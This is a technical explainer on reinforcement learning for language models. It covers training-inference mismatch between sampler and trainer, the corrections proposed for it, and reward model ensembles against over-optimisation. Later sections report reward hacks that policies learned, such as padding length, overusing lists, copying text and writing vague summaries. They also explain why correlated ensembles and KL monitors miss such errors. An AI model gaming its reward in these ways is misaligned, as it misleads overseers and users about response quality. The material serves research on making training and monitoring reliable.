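The policy gradient and the KL estimates are both meant to average over responses sampled from the policy being trained. In most reinforcement learning systems for language models, the responses come from a slightly different policy, because an inference engine generates the text and a separate training engine computes the gradients. The two engines load the same weights but assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This difference is called *training-inference mismatch*.

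Generating a text token by token takes longer than evaluating the finished text, and *QaRL* (Gu, Wang et al., 2026) reports that generation takes up roughly 70% of training time. To save time, engineers generate text with an inference engine such as vLLM, which is optimised for fast generation, and compute gradients with a separate training engine such as FSDP.

Call the model as the inference engine runs it the *sampler*, with probabilities q, and the model as the training engine runs it the *trainer*, with probabilities p. The intended gradient and the computed one are

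intended: E[ r(y) ∇log p(y) ], with y drawn from p

computed: E[ r(y) ∇log p(y) ], with y drawn from q

As with the vanishing KL penalty, more samples do not close this gap and code review does not find it.

### Where the two programs disagree

Computers round numbers, and the number format determines how coarsely. Most developers train in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. In FP16, also a 16-bit format, it is about 1.001. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) regard BF16's coarse rounding as the root cause of the mismatch.

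Rounding also makes the order of addition matter. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit format that contains 2 and 3 but nothing in between. In that format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2, because 2.5 rounds down to 2 both times. The same thing happens, with smaller rounding errors, when a 16-bit model adds thousands of terms.

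Kernels, the small programs that run on a graphics processor, split long sums into pieces. In many kernels, the split depends on how much text is being processed at once, so the order of addition does too. The probability computed for a sentence can therefore depend on which other requests are in its batch. The trainer processes whole responses in parallel, so its kernels rarely split sums the same way as the sampler's.

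Mixture-of-experts models amplify these differences. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts the router picks, which affects the computation in every later layer. *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao et al., 2026) compared two engines at 6,000 positions in text from one such model. On average, the engines chose different experts in 3.69 of 24 layers, and they agreed in every layer at only 8% of positions. Their log-probabilities differed by more than 0.5 in 9.87% of comparisons, against 0.003% for a conventional model. The share was still 4.51% at positions where the engines agreed in every layer, so routing differences at the same position don't explain all of these gaps, but routing differences earlier in the text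 may have contributed.

Some developers knowingly widen the gap to save memory and time. They *quantise* the sampler, storing its weights in 8 or even 4 bits, while the trainer usually stays at 16. In *FP8-RL*, Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that 8-bit generation was 10–20% faster for an 8-billion-parameter model and 30–50% faster for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

Sampling settings can add a separate error, which has a simple fix. With top-p sampling, the engine draws only from the most probable tokens, for example those that make up 95% of the total probability, and rescales their probabilities. A token with probability 0.19 then appears 20% of the time, so if the engine reports 0.19, the trainer uses the wrong q. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, also list retokenisation, another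 error with a simple fix. If the sampler passes on text instead of token numbers, the trainer may split the same words into different tokens.

Finally, the sampler and the trainer may have different weights. In asynchronous training, the sampler keeps generating text with old weights while the trainer updates its own. Marek and Ryabinin note that some coding tasks take hours or days, so different parts of one response can come from different versions of the model. This *policy lag* would remain even if both programs made no arithmetic errors.

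### How small gaps multiply

The gap at one token is

δ_t = log p(y_t|y_<t) − log q(y_t|y_<t)

and the token's importance ratio is w_t = p/q = e^(δ_t). The ratio for a whole response is the product of its token ratios, or e raised to the sum of the gaps. The table shows how a gap of 0.02 per token, a difference of about 2% in probability, grows with length. The last column gives the typical size of the ratio when the signs are random.

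| Response length | All gaps in one direction | Gaps with random signs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| 500 tokens | 22,000 | 1.6 |
| 2,000 tokens | 2 × 10^17 | 2.4 |

In practice, the gaps cancel only partly, because the average of δ_t over the sampler's own text is −KL(q ‖ p), which is never positive. The sum therefore tends to move in one direction. Li and colleagues measured a gap of about 0.02 per token with an 8-bit sampler. The sum reached 8.9 on long responses, a factor of about 7,300, even though no response in their runs exceeded 377 tokens.

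The average also hides a few large disagreements. Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, examined a sentence that begins "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The two engines nearly agreed on most of its tokens, but after "states" the sampler's first choice was "that", while the trainer's was a colon and a blank line.

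### A teacher that moves with its student

Supervised fine-tuning works well on text from an entirely different model, so it is not obvious why reinforcement learning should be sensitive to rounding. Marek and Ryabinin explain it with a case in which every response earns a reward of 1. There is nothing to learn, and with samples from p the average gradient is zero, because ∇log p averages to zero. With samples from q it becomes

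E[ ∇log p(y) ] = −∇KL(q ‖ p)

and training pulls the trainer toward the sampler. For general rewards, the update at a given prefix splits into two terms:

E[ R ∇log p ] = E[R] · E[∇log p] + Cov(R, ∇log p)

with every average taken over q. The covariance contains what the rewards reveal about the tokens. Marek and Ryabinin call the other term *drift*, since it depends only on the average reward.

Online training can turn a small, constant rounding error in the sampler into a large drift in the model. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model chooses between two equally good words, A and B, each with probability 0.5, and that rounding in the sampler always adds 0.04 to the log-odds of A. The sampler then writes A 51% of the time. If the sampler never changed, the trainer's probability of A would soon settle at 51%. In online training, however, the code copies the trainer's updated weights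 back to the sampler, where rounding adds another 0.04. With a step size of 1 and the same reward of 1 for every response, the probability of A reaches 90% after about 330 updates.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which weakens drift but doesn't remove it. Partway through a response, the expected score is still positive if the start is promising and negative if it contains a mistake. Drift therefore pulls the trainer toward the sampler after a promising start and away from it after a mistake. Marek and Ryabinin tested this on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, by adding a slight offset to the sampler's weights. Training was most stable with group-centred rewards and least stable with rewards of 1 and 0.

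### Training with an exactly matching sampler

Training can collapse for many reasons, including a poor learning rate or a flawed reward. To isolate the effect of the mismatch, Zhong and colleagues built VeXact, an inference engine whose token probabilities match those of the FSDP trainer bit for bit. VeXact uses the trainer's model code and kernels and fixes how each kernel divides and orders its sums. They could then run the same training with either vLLM or VeXact as the sampler, using the VeXact run as an exact reference for this one approximation.

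The main comparison used REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, with one update per batch, so neither policy lag nor ratio clipping could affect the results. The model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, trained on competition mathematics with responses of up to 20,480 tokens. With vLLM, the model improved until about step 280 and then got worse. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on the AIME 2024 competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, training stayed stable, the reward reached 0.753, and the AIME score reached 0.534.

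A conventional 1.7-billion-parameter model showed the same contrast, so the effect does not require expert routing. Zhong and colleagues report repeats with other random seeds only for smaller GRPO runs, where VeXact again stayed stable. The large comparison therefore shows that ordinary mismatch can ruin a run, but not how often it does.

The collapse was visible in the REINFORCE runs because the loss and the size of the gradient became erratic along with the reward. The GRPO runs were harder to interpret.

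### Why recomputing and passing on probabilities both fail

GRPO takes several gradient steps on each batch, four in this experiment. To account for how the policy changes between steps, it multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the old policy, which generated the batch. The old probability can come from either the trainer or the sampler. With *recomputation*, the trainer recomputes the sampled tokens' probabilities before the first step. With *bypass*, the sampler passes on the probabilities it used.

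Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with vLLM under both recomputation and bypass, and compared the results with VeXact, which kept the training reward near 0.93. Under recomputation, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, then collapsed to nearly zero around step 1,665. Under bypass, the reward fell to about 0.4 but stayed above zero.

Recomputation divides one trainer probability by another. At the first step every ratio is exactly 1, as it would be if the trainer had generated the text, so the formula leaves out a mismatch that is still present in the data. The KL monitors, k1 and k3, also missed the mismatch because they compared the trainer with its own earlier version and never with the sampler. Both stayed nearly flat for about 700 steps while the reward was already falling. Zhong and colleagues also measured how much recomputation changed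 each token's contribution to the loss. The change was larger for tokens from below-average responses than from above-average ones, so it was a bias that would not average out.

Bypass divides by the probability that produced the token, and its KL monitors did rise. Ignoring clipping, the resulting ratio corrects the gradient for the trainer's next-token distribution. But the sampler generates the next batch, and an inference engine normally serves the model to users too. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the optimiser exploits rounding quirks that are present in the trainer but not in the sampler.

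To check this, they recomputed the log-probabilities of earlier responses after each update in the first ten steps of training on grade-school mathematics. An update should raise the probability of tokens from above-average responses and lower that of the others. With the ordinary sampler, 17.3% of tokens changed in the wrong direction, and with VeXact none did. The zero is surprising, because all tokens share the same weights and even an exact gradient step can lower the probability of one token it should raise while raising many others. Ten steps are also weak evidence for the cause of a decline that took hundreds, and this explanation is much less well established than the damage to the reward.

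### Reweighting and rejecting samples

Multiplying each response's gradient by its full importance ratio, p(y)/q(y), would make the average exactly right for the trainer, but the table above suggests that these ratios vary too much to be practical. Most code instead corrects each token separately, which adjusts for the choice of that token but not for the sampler's choice of the prefix before it. Even token ratios can be very noisy. Yu and colleagues calculated that, for a trained mixture-of-experts model, exact token ratios raise their bound on the sampling error more than twentyfold.

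*Truncated importance sampling* (TIS) caps the ratio of the trainer's token probability to the sampler's, usually at 2. If the trainer gives a token probability 0.10 and the sampler gives it 0.01, the correct weight is 10, but TIS uses 2, which biases the update. Despite this bias, TIS worked well in tests by Qiu and colleagues. Their 8-billion-parameter model lost accuracy with an 8-bit sampler, and TIS brought it back in line with 16-bit training.

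Yu and colleagues found that a fixed cap affects mostly the tokens of which a model is unsure. They write the ratio as

w = p + (1 − p)e^ε

where ε is the difference between the two engines in log-odds. For ε = 1, a token with p = 0.05 has a ratio of 2.63, above the cap, while one with p = 0.99 has a ratio of 1.02. The size of ε hardly depends on p, so both tokens are equally unusual. Yu and colleagues therefore tighten the cap as p rises, a method they call calibrated importance sampling.

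On a small mixture-of-experts model, their method averaged 34.8% on five mathematics tests, against 31.4% for TIS and 31.0% without correction. Lowering the fixed cap to 1.13, so that it truncated about as many tokens as their method did, reduced the average to 8.9%, so where the bias falls clearly mattered here. But the best competing method scored 34.2%, and on Qwen3-30B-A3B all the methods scored between 68.3% and 69.9%, up from 67.8% before training.

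Developers can also discard whole responses on which the engines disagree too much. The remaining sample then over-represents text on which the engines agree. If the code sums k3 over the tokens to measure disagreement, long responses are more likely to exceed a fixed threshold, because k3 is never negative. Zhong and colleagues found that TIS combined with such rejection followed the VeXact run closely. Rejecting responses by the gap between the engines at the old weights worked better than using a ratio that included changes in the policy. They warn that choosing the thresholds is largely guesswork without an exact run for comparison.

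### Making the programs agree

These corrections are designed to find the best weights for the trainer, but Qi and colleagues point out that these need not be the best weights for the sampler. None of the corrections therefore helps with the model that users receive. Qi and colleagues prefer to remove the mismatch at its source by running both programs in FP16, which made the gap over whole responses about 24 times smaller.

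To compare methods, they collected 1,460 mathematics problems that their starting model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A model trained with a sound algorithm should eventually solve nearly all of them. In one software library, BF16 training with GRPO peaked at 73% and then collapsed. Adding TIS raised the peak to 82% but only delayed the collapse. Rejecting whole responses kept training stable and reached 95%, but it was slow. Plain importance-weighted training in FP16 reached 99%.

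FP16 can't represent numbers above about 65,000, and very small gradients round to zero unless the code scales them up first. Gu and colleagues report that their gradients became invalid when they stored the main copy of the weights in FP16. FP16's finer rounding also doesn't guarantee that two routers will pick the same experts, and Yu and colleagues gained almost nothing from it on their small mixture-of-experts model, which scored 31.02% with FP16 and 30.99% without any correction.

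*Routing replay* records which experts the sampler chose and makes the trainer use the same ones. This introduces a different, small error, because the trainer computes a gradient through experts it might not have chosen. A simpler measure for 8-bit samplers is to leave the router unquantised. Qiu and colleagues found that a 16-bit router brought the mismatch close to that of full 16-bit generation, and that a 32-bit router gave little further improvement.

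Batch-invariant kernels, which VeXact uses, compute every sum in the same order whatever the batch. They add no bias, but Gu and colleagues say that full bitwise agreement makes generation about half as fast. Their own method, QaRL, instead has the trainer compute probabilities in the same low-bit format as the sampler. On Qwen3-30B-A3B it averaged 51.2 on mathematics tests, compared with 45.7 when only the sampler was quantised and 52.1 for 16-bit training. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the trainer has to treat the slope as 1 to get a gradient. This is also an approximation, but in this test it did far less damage than the mismatch it replaced.

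### Fixed gaps and growing gaps

Marek and Ryabinin's *score centering*, published in September 2026, removes drift by subtracting the sampler's average of ∇log p from each token's gradient, so a constant reward again produces no update on average. The result is still slightly biased because it measures the covariance between reward and gradient over the sampler's choices instead of the trainer's. Storing the sampler's full distributions could take 20 terabytes per batch, so they store probabilities for only the 128 most probable tokens and fill in the rest from the trainer.

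They also trained Qwen3-30B-A3B stably for 800 steps with an 8-bit sampler and no correction, which is the best evidence that mismatch can be harmless. Training failed only with coarser rounding. When they also stored the model's working memory of earlier tokens in 4 bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% training accuracy and TIS 51%. At the coarsest setting, score centering reached 30%, TIS 12% and every other method less than 5%.

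This seems to conflict with the VeXact result, in which a version of the same model collapsed with an ordinary sampler. Marek and Ryabinin argue that drift accumulates, so mild mismatch needs more steps to do harm. The difference in response length may also have mattered, since they used short responses and those in the VeXact experiment ran to 20,480 tokens. Nobody has yet varied length and precision together.

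In October 2026, Li and colleagues separated rounding from lag by having the trainer evaluate each token at the sampler's old weights. The rounding gap stayed near 0.02 per token throughout training, while the lag grew a hundredfold because the trainer's own updates produce it. Any bias that a correction leaves in one update increases the next lag, which adds to the bias in the following update.

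Qwen3-0.6B was trained for 40 steps on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. One sampler used 8-bit arithmetic with the current weights, and another used 16-bit arithmetic but kept its initial weights throughout.

| Correction | Test accuracy, 8-bit sampler | Test accuracy, outdated sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| TIS | 43.2% | 20.9% |
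| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| TIS with score centering | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Training with an up-to-date 16-bit sampler gave 46.5%, and the untrained model scored 8.2%. Score centering was therefore enough to correct for rounding but not for lag, where importance weights helped more.

Importance weights stop working once a few tokens carry most of the weight. On Qwen3-1.7B, TIS began to fail at step 11, when the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative, fell below half the batch. Li and colleagues therefore copy the current model weights to the sampler whenever this happens. Together with centering and clipping, this gave 51.9% accuracy, compared with 57.6% for training without lag. Each run needed only one such copy in 40 steps.

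Without the copying, two of three runs fell below the accuracy of the untrained model, and a KL monitor computed on the sampler's text showed nothing unusual. The trainer had moved toward tokens that the outdated sampler almost never produced, so those tokens were missing from the text the monitor used. The shift was visible only in the trainer's own responses. These were short runs of small models on one puzzle, but the monitor missed the shift because its samples came from the sampler, which could happen with a model of any size.

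Lag is less of a problem for an objective that never assumes fresh samples. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, start from the exact solution of a KL-penalised objective with the sampler as the reference. It implies

β log( π⋆(y)/q(y) ) = r(y) − V

for every response y, where V is a constant for each prompt that the code can estimate from the sampler's rewards. They train the policy to satisfy this equation by least squares, which is valid whichever model wrote y. On programming tasks, their method stayed stable with a lag of about 400 gradient steps and no importance ratios. It matched or beat a public GRPO-trained model with about a third as many generated responses. The penalty does not tie the model to its original reference, however, because q changes at every synchronisation.

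### Approximations inside the update

Researchers had doubts about policy gradients well before these systems existed. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues examined PPO, the algorithm GRPO is based on, on simulated control tasks. With the usual number of samples, the estimated gradient correlated poorly with the true one, and the objective the code optimized often didn't match the true reward. The agents still learned, which is more reassuring about variance than about bias, because a noisy gradient can be right on average.

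PPO and GRPO both clip the ratio r between the current and the old policy. For a token with advantage A, meaning how far its response scored above the group's average, they maximise

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

With ε = 0.2, a token from a good response stops contributing to the update once r exceeds 1.2, and a token from a bad response stops once r falls below 0.8. Clipping takes little compute, but it is an imperfect substitute for a limit on how far the policy may move per batch. Ritter and colleagues note that every ratio starts at 1, so clipping cannot limit the first step, and it does not pull the policy back afterwards. Gu and colleagues point out that clipping sets no upper limit on r for tokens from bad responses. If the probability of such a token rises from 0.02 to 0.05, the update uses its full ratio of 2.5, whereas the same rise from 0.77 to 0.80 gives a ratio of only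 1.04.

Clipping also depends on which probabilities the code uses for the old policy. Marek and Ryabinin found that PPO still worked when they updated the sampler only every 64 steps, whereas in Li and colleagues' experiments an outdated sampler reduced PPO's accuracy to zero. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the denominator of the probability ratio. Their version of PPO divided by the trainer's probabilities from just before the current batch, so the ratio did not include the lag from earlier batches.

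GRPO also changes the gradient by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and by dividing each response's loss by the response's length. The standard deviation is 0.33 if one of eight responses is correct and 0.5 if four are, so the first division gives the harder prompt about 1.5 times the relative weight. It does the same for a prompt that the model solves seven times out of eight. Dividing by length spreads a fixed penalty over the whole response, so a model can reduce the penalty per token by writing longer wrong answers. Each token of a wrong answer with 1,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty it would receive in one with 100.

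Qi and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes both divisions. The distortions these divisions cause would remain even with an exact sum over all possible responses, so they are strictly changes to the objective, not approximation errors. But they are easy to miss in a method described as maximising the average reward.

### From mathematics to safety training

Almost all of these experiments trained models on mathematics or number puzzles, and the rest on programming. None measured whether mismatch makes a model more deceptive, more flattering or less likely to refuse a harmful request. The reason for concern is that RLHF can use the same inference engines, training engines and update rules. RLHF responses are often shorter than long chains of mathematical reasoning, so less mismatch should accumulate. But RLHF rewards come from a learned model, which may make a slow decline harder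 to notice than a falling rate of correct answers.

The algebra identifies one way mismatch would enter RLHF. Adding a constant to every reward-model score doesn't change the average gradient when the samples come from the trainer. With samples from q, the constant multiplies the drift unless the code subtracts it through a baseline.

The KL penalty is also affected. If the code averages log p − log π_ref over the sampler's responses, it obtains

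KL(q ‖ π_ref) − KL(q ‖ p)

which is smaller than the sampler's true distance from the reference. If that distance were 20 and the two engines were 5 apart over a typical response, the log would show 15, and k1 in reward would charge for 15. The model would have moved further from its reference than the penalty registered.

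## Reward model ensembles and the errors their members share

Even an exact policy gradient pushes the policy toward any response that the reward model overrates. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it penalizes good and bad changes alike. A more direct defence is to estimate how uncertain each reward is and reduce the uncertain ones.

Many reward functions fit the same preference comparisons about equally well but score unfamiliar text very differently. Ideally, a developer would score each response with all of these functions and measure the spread. A high average with a wide spread would be a warning that the score may be spurious.

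Developers can't train every such function, so they train a *reward model ensemble*, often of five models, and measure the spread among those. The members usually start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same comparisons. They differ only in a random seed, which sets the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training data. Developers are therefore using the spread over a few similar functions to approximate the spread over all the reward functions that the data allow. If the labelers themselves favoured padded answers, every function that fits their choices would too, and that error would be in the objective, not the approximation.

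### Ways of combining the scores

Let r₁, …, r_K be the scores that K members give to one response, and r̄ their mean. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rewards for training:

mean: r̄ = (1/K) Σ r_i

minimum: min_i r_i

variance-penalised: r̄ − λ · (1/K) Σ (r_i − r̄)²

The setting λ controls how heavily disagreement among the reward models is penalized. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also tried the median and the mean minus the standard deviation.

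An invented example with five members shows what these rules can and can't do:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalised, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 2.5 from every member | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Trick that fools one member | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Trick that fools every member | 5 from every member | 5 | 5 | 5 |

All three rules rank the trick that works on every member above the sound answer. Only the mean also ranks the trick that works on just one member above the sound answer.

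The rules also require the members' scores to be comparable, but Bradley–Terry training fixes only the gaps between scores. One member may therefore score every response to a prompt 10 points higher than the others do. That member's score will never be the minimum, and the variance will be large even if the members agree on the gaps. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, describes this step as crucial and often overlooked.

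### Nine members that count as two

Let e_i be the error in member i's score. Suppose that the errors average to zero, each has variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. The variance of the mean error ē then contains K variances and K(K − 1) covariances:

Var(ē) = (1/K²) [ Kσ² + K(K − 1)ρσ² ] = σ² [ ρ + (1 − ρ)/K ]

Adding members shrinks (1 − ρ)/K but leaves ρ untouched. With independent errors the variance would be σ²/K, so the correlated ensemble is worth

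K_eff = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent members. However large K becomes, this number stays below 1/ρ.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.44 among nine AI judges, which are language models prompted to choose the better of two responses. The formula gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44) ≈ 1.99 effective members. A hundred judges with the same average correlation would have 2.24 effective members.

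Correlation also hides the error that it leaves behind. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive the expected disagreement D, meaning the average variance of the members' scores around their mean. If no member has a constant offset, it is

E[D] = σ² (1 − ρ)(K − 1)/K

This adds up with Var(ē) to exactly σ². As correlation rises, error moves out of the disagreement, which a developer can see, and into the mean, where it is invisible. For nine members:

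| Correlation | Variance of the mean error | Expected disagreement | Effective members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11σ² | 0.89σ² | 9 |
| 0.44 | 0.50σ² | 0.50σ² | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.91σ² | 0.09σ² | 1.1 |

A developer who took low disagreement as a sign of reliability would trust the ensemble in the last row most, even though its mean is the least accurate.

### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

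Suppose five members all give a response a score of 5. The response may deserve a 5, or it may deserve a 1 and every member may have scored it 4 too high. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can tell the cases apart. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every member's error leaves every score unchanged. Finding a shared error therefore requires information from outside the ensemble or an assumption about the errors.

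Training makes this worse because it searches for high scores. The simplest search is *best-of-n sampling*, in which a model writes n responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. For bell-shaped errors, Afrin and Shihab show that the ensemble overrates the winner by at most √(2v ln n) on average, where v is the variance of the mean error. With σ = 1 and n = 64, this limit is 2.9 for a single model, 0.96 for nine independent models, and 2.0 for nine models whose errors have a correlation of 0.44.

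### Over-optimisation with a simulated human

*Over-optimisation* occurs when a policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while the quality of its responses falls. Tracking it with human raters would require new ratings throughout training, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large "gold" reward model instead. They had it label pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and trained a policy against a proxy. The gold model then scored the policy's responses.

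Coste and colleagues recount that Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a gold model with 6.9 billion parameters. Larger proxies and more training data reduced over-optimisation but never eliminated it.

Coste and colleagues used the same design to test ensembles. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their gold model had 7 billion, and the proxies in the main experiments had 44 million. Each ensemble contained five proxies trained on the same 46,000 prompts. They also repeated the test with a random 25% of the labels flipped, because human labelers often disagree.

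The best-of-n experiments used values of n up to 12,500. Ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Optimising the minimum of the members' scores or a variance-penalised score showed no over-optimisation, but optimising the mean did when the labels were noisy.

The ensembles worked less well under reinforcement learning with PPO. Taking the minimum of the members' scores or penalising their variance reduced over-optimisation, but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single proxy needed β = 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. With noisy labels, the members' disagreement grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on their mean score, but the variance penalty limited the growth to about 20%.

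The design probably overstates the benefit of ensembles, because random label flips contain no systematic preference that every member could learn. Coste and colleagues also measured the PPO policy's drift with k2, one of the KL approximations described earlier. Most runs stayed below 150, and the plots cut off those that went further. The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so k2 is on average at least half the square of the true divergence. A reading of 150 for whole responses therefore means a true divergence of at most √300, or about 17. The approximation distorts the horizontal axis of the plots but not the gold scores.

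### Members with separate pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, used human labels and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five copies of T5, an older language model, at each of three sizes up to 3 billion parameters. At each size, the copies differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models for every task and size. This let them compare *fine-tune ensembles*, whose members share one pretrained copy, with *pretrain ensembles*, whose members each start from a different copy.

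The 25 models performed almost identically on ordinary test data. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores diverged when one of them chose the responses by best-of-64 sampling. The average score from the choosing model rose from 0.67 to 2.88, while models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy gave the chosen summaries 2.63 and models from other copies gave them 2.35. Comparing the choosing model with its close relatives therefore revealed less than half of the excess found by comparing it with separately pretrained models (0.25 against 0.53).

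Pretrain ensembles also led to better summaries, as judged by a larger T5 reward model. Summaries chosen by the mean score of a pretrain ensemble beat those of the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a fine-tune ensemble and 85.3% for a single model.

In reinforcement learning, the gap was widest for small reward models and weak KL penalties. The table shows the larger model's average score for dialogue-assistant policies trained against the smallest reward models.

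| KL penalty β | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble, mean | Pretrain ensemble, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |

All three columns improve when the penalty doubles, so even the pretrain ensemble allowed over-optimisation at the weaker setting. The larger T5 model may also have understated the over-optimisation, because it was trained on the same preference data as the models it was checking. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when they used PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those data, as the judge.

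### The hacks that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues then found five specific reward hacks that pretrain ensembles failed to stop. About 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data were lists, compared with about half of the policy's answers after training against the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the post. A news summariser trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

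The preference data contained weak versions of some of these patterns. For example, labelers had slightly favoured longer Reddit summaries, and every ensemble member learned this preference and applied it to summaries far longer than those in the data. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles show uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad examples but too little far from the training data.

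An invented example shows how this defeats the usual rules for combining members' scores. Suppose all five members reward length, adding 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for every extra 100 words, while readers gain nothing from the extra text. The minimum score then rises by 0.8 points per 100 words without limit, and the mean minus the standard deviation rises by 0.86. A variance penalty with λ = 0.5 stops the growth only at 5,000 extra words, where the penalty, which grows with the square of the extra length, begins to rise faster than the mean.

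In these experiments, the choice of members mattered more than the rule for combining their scores. The mean usually did as well as any other rule, and the minimum was generally worse, whereas Coste and colleagues had found the minimum safer than the mean. This may be because averaging is enough when the members' separate errors are small, and no rule helps with the errors they share.

### Cheaper members

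An ensemble of five reward models with 7 billion parameters each has to store 35 billion parameters and evaluate every response five times. Pretraining each model separately takes far more compute. Most later ensembles therefore share more of the network, and any error in the shared part affects every member.

The reward model ensemble that needs the least compute puts several small scoring networks, called *heads*, on one frozen language model. Each head receives the same *embedding*, a list of numbers that summarises the prompt and response. If a correct proof and a confident wrong one have nearly the same embedding, every head will give the two proofs nearly the same score.

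*Monte Carlo dropout* needs only one trained model. It scores a response several times, switching off a different random set of the model's internal units each time, and measures the spread of the scores. The spread shows how sensitive the model is to losing a small share of its units, but it can't represent a very different reward function that would fit the data equally well. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that dropout may be overconfident far from the training data in the same way as ensembles, though they did not test this.

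LoRA members, which are low-rank adapters on one shared frozen model, fall in between. They can differ in both how they process a response and how they score it. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that even these ensembles need extra memory and computation.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that plain LoRA ensembles estimated uncertainty poorly. They hypothesise that the members are too similar because each learns only a small update to the same weights. To make the members more diverse, they stack the members' A matrices, one of the two thin matrices in each adapter, and reward a large *nuclear norm*, the sum of the stack's singular values. Singular values measure how far a matrix extends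 in each independent direction. They use the nuclear norm as a substitute for the matrix's rank, which counts those directions but is too hard to optimise directly.

For example, if two members have one row each, both of length 1, and the rows are identical, the singular values of the stack are √2 and 0, which sum to about 1.41. If the rows are at right angles, the singular values are 1 and 1, which sum to 2. Zhai and colleagues divide the sum by the overall size of the stack so that longer rows alone don't raise the result.

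Diversifying the ensemble made its uncertainty estimates more useful during training. The plain ensemble's uncertainty rose quickly at first and then barely distinguished good responses from those of an over-optimised policy, while the diverse ensemble's uncertainty rose steadily. On ordinary test data, the benefit was small or absent. For a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 72.0% and calibration error, the gap between predicted and observed preference rates, fell from 0.496 to 0.485. For a smaller model, accuracy did not change and calibration was very slightly worse.

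Diversity alone did not prevent over-optimisation when the policy was trained on the ensemble's mean score. Over-optimisation disappeared only when Zhai and colleagues subtracted the ensemble's uncertainty from the reward. Their experiments did not show whether the members made different errors when a policy exploited the reward in the same way. Members whose weight matrices point in different directions can still all score long answers too highly, so different weights are only indirect evidence of different errors.

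### Comparisons on newer models

*RewardUQ* compares small heads, LoRA members, dropout and a Bayesian alternative to an ensemble. The Bayesian method keeps one linear scoring layer and calculates its uncertainty as

u = √( zᵀ H⁻¹ z )

where z is the response's embedding and H records which directions the training comparisons covered. An embedding in a well-covered direction has low uncertainty, and one in a rarely seen direction has high uncertainty. A formula thus replaces the handful of members, but only for the last layer. An error in the embedding itself remains invisible.

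The comparison used three preference datasets and models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Its main metric rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. No method did best in every case, and model size and starting point mattered most. Heads and the Bayesian layer did well on a model already trained extensively as a reward model. LoRA and dropout did better on a general language model, since both also adjust the layers beneath the reward score.

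Ensemble members that start from the same strong reward model also inherit its mistakes. This may cause problems that *RewardUQ* could not detect, because it includes no reinforcement learning and scores the members on a fixed benchmark, not on responses from a policy that has learned to exploit them.

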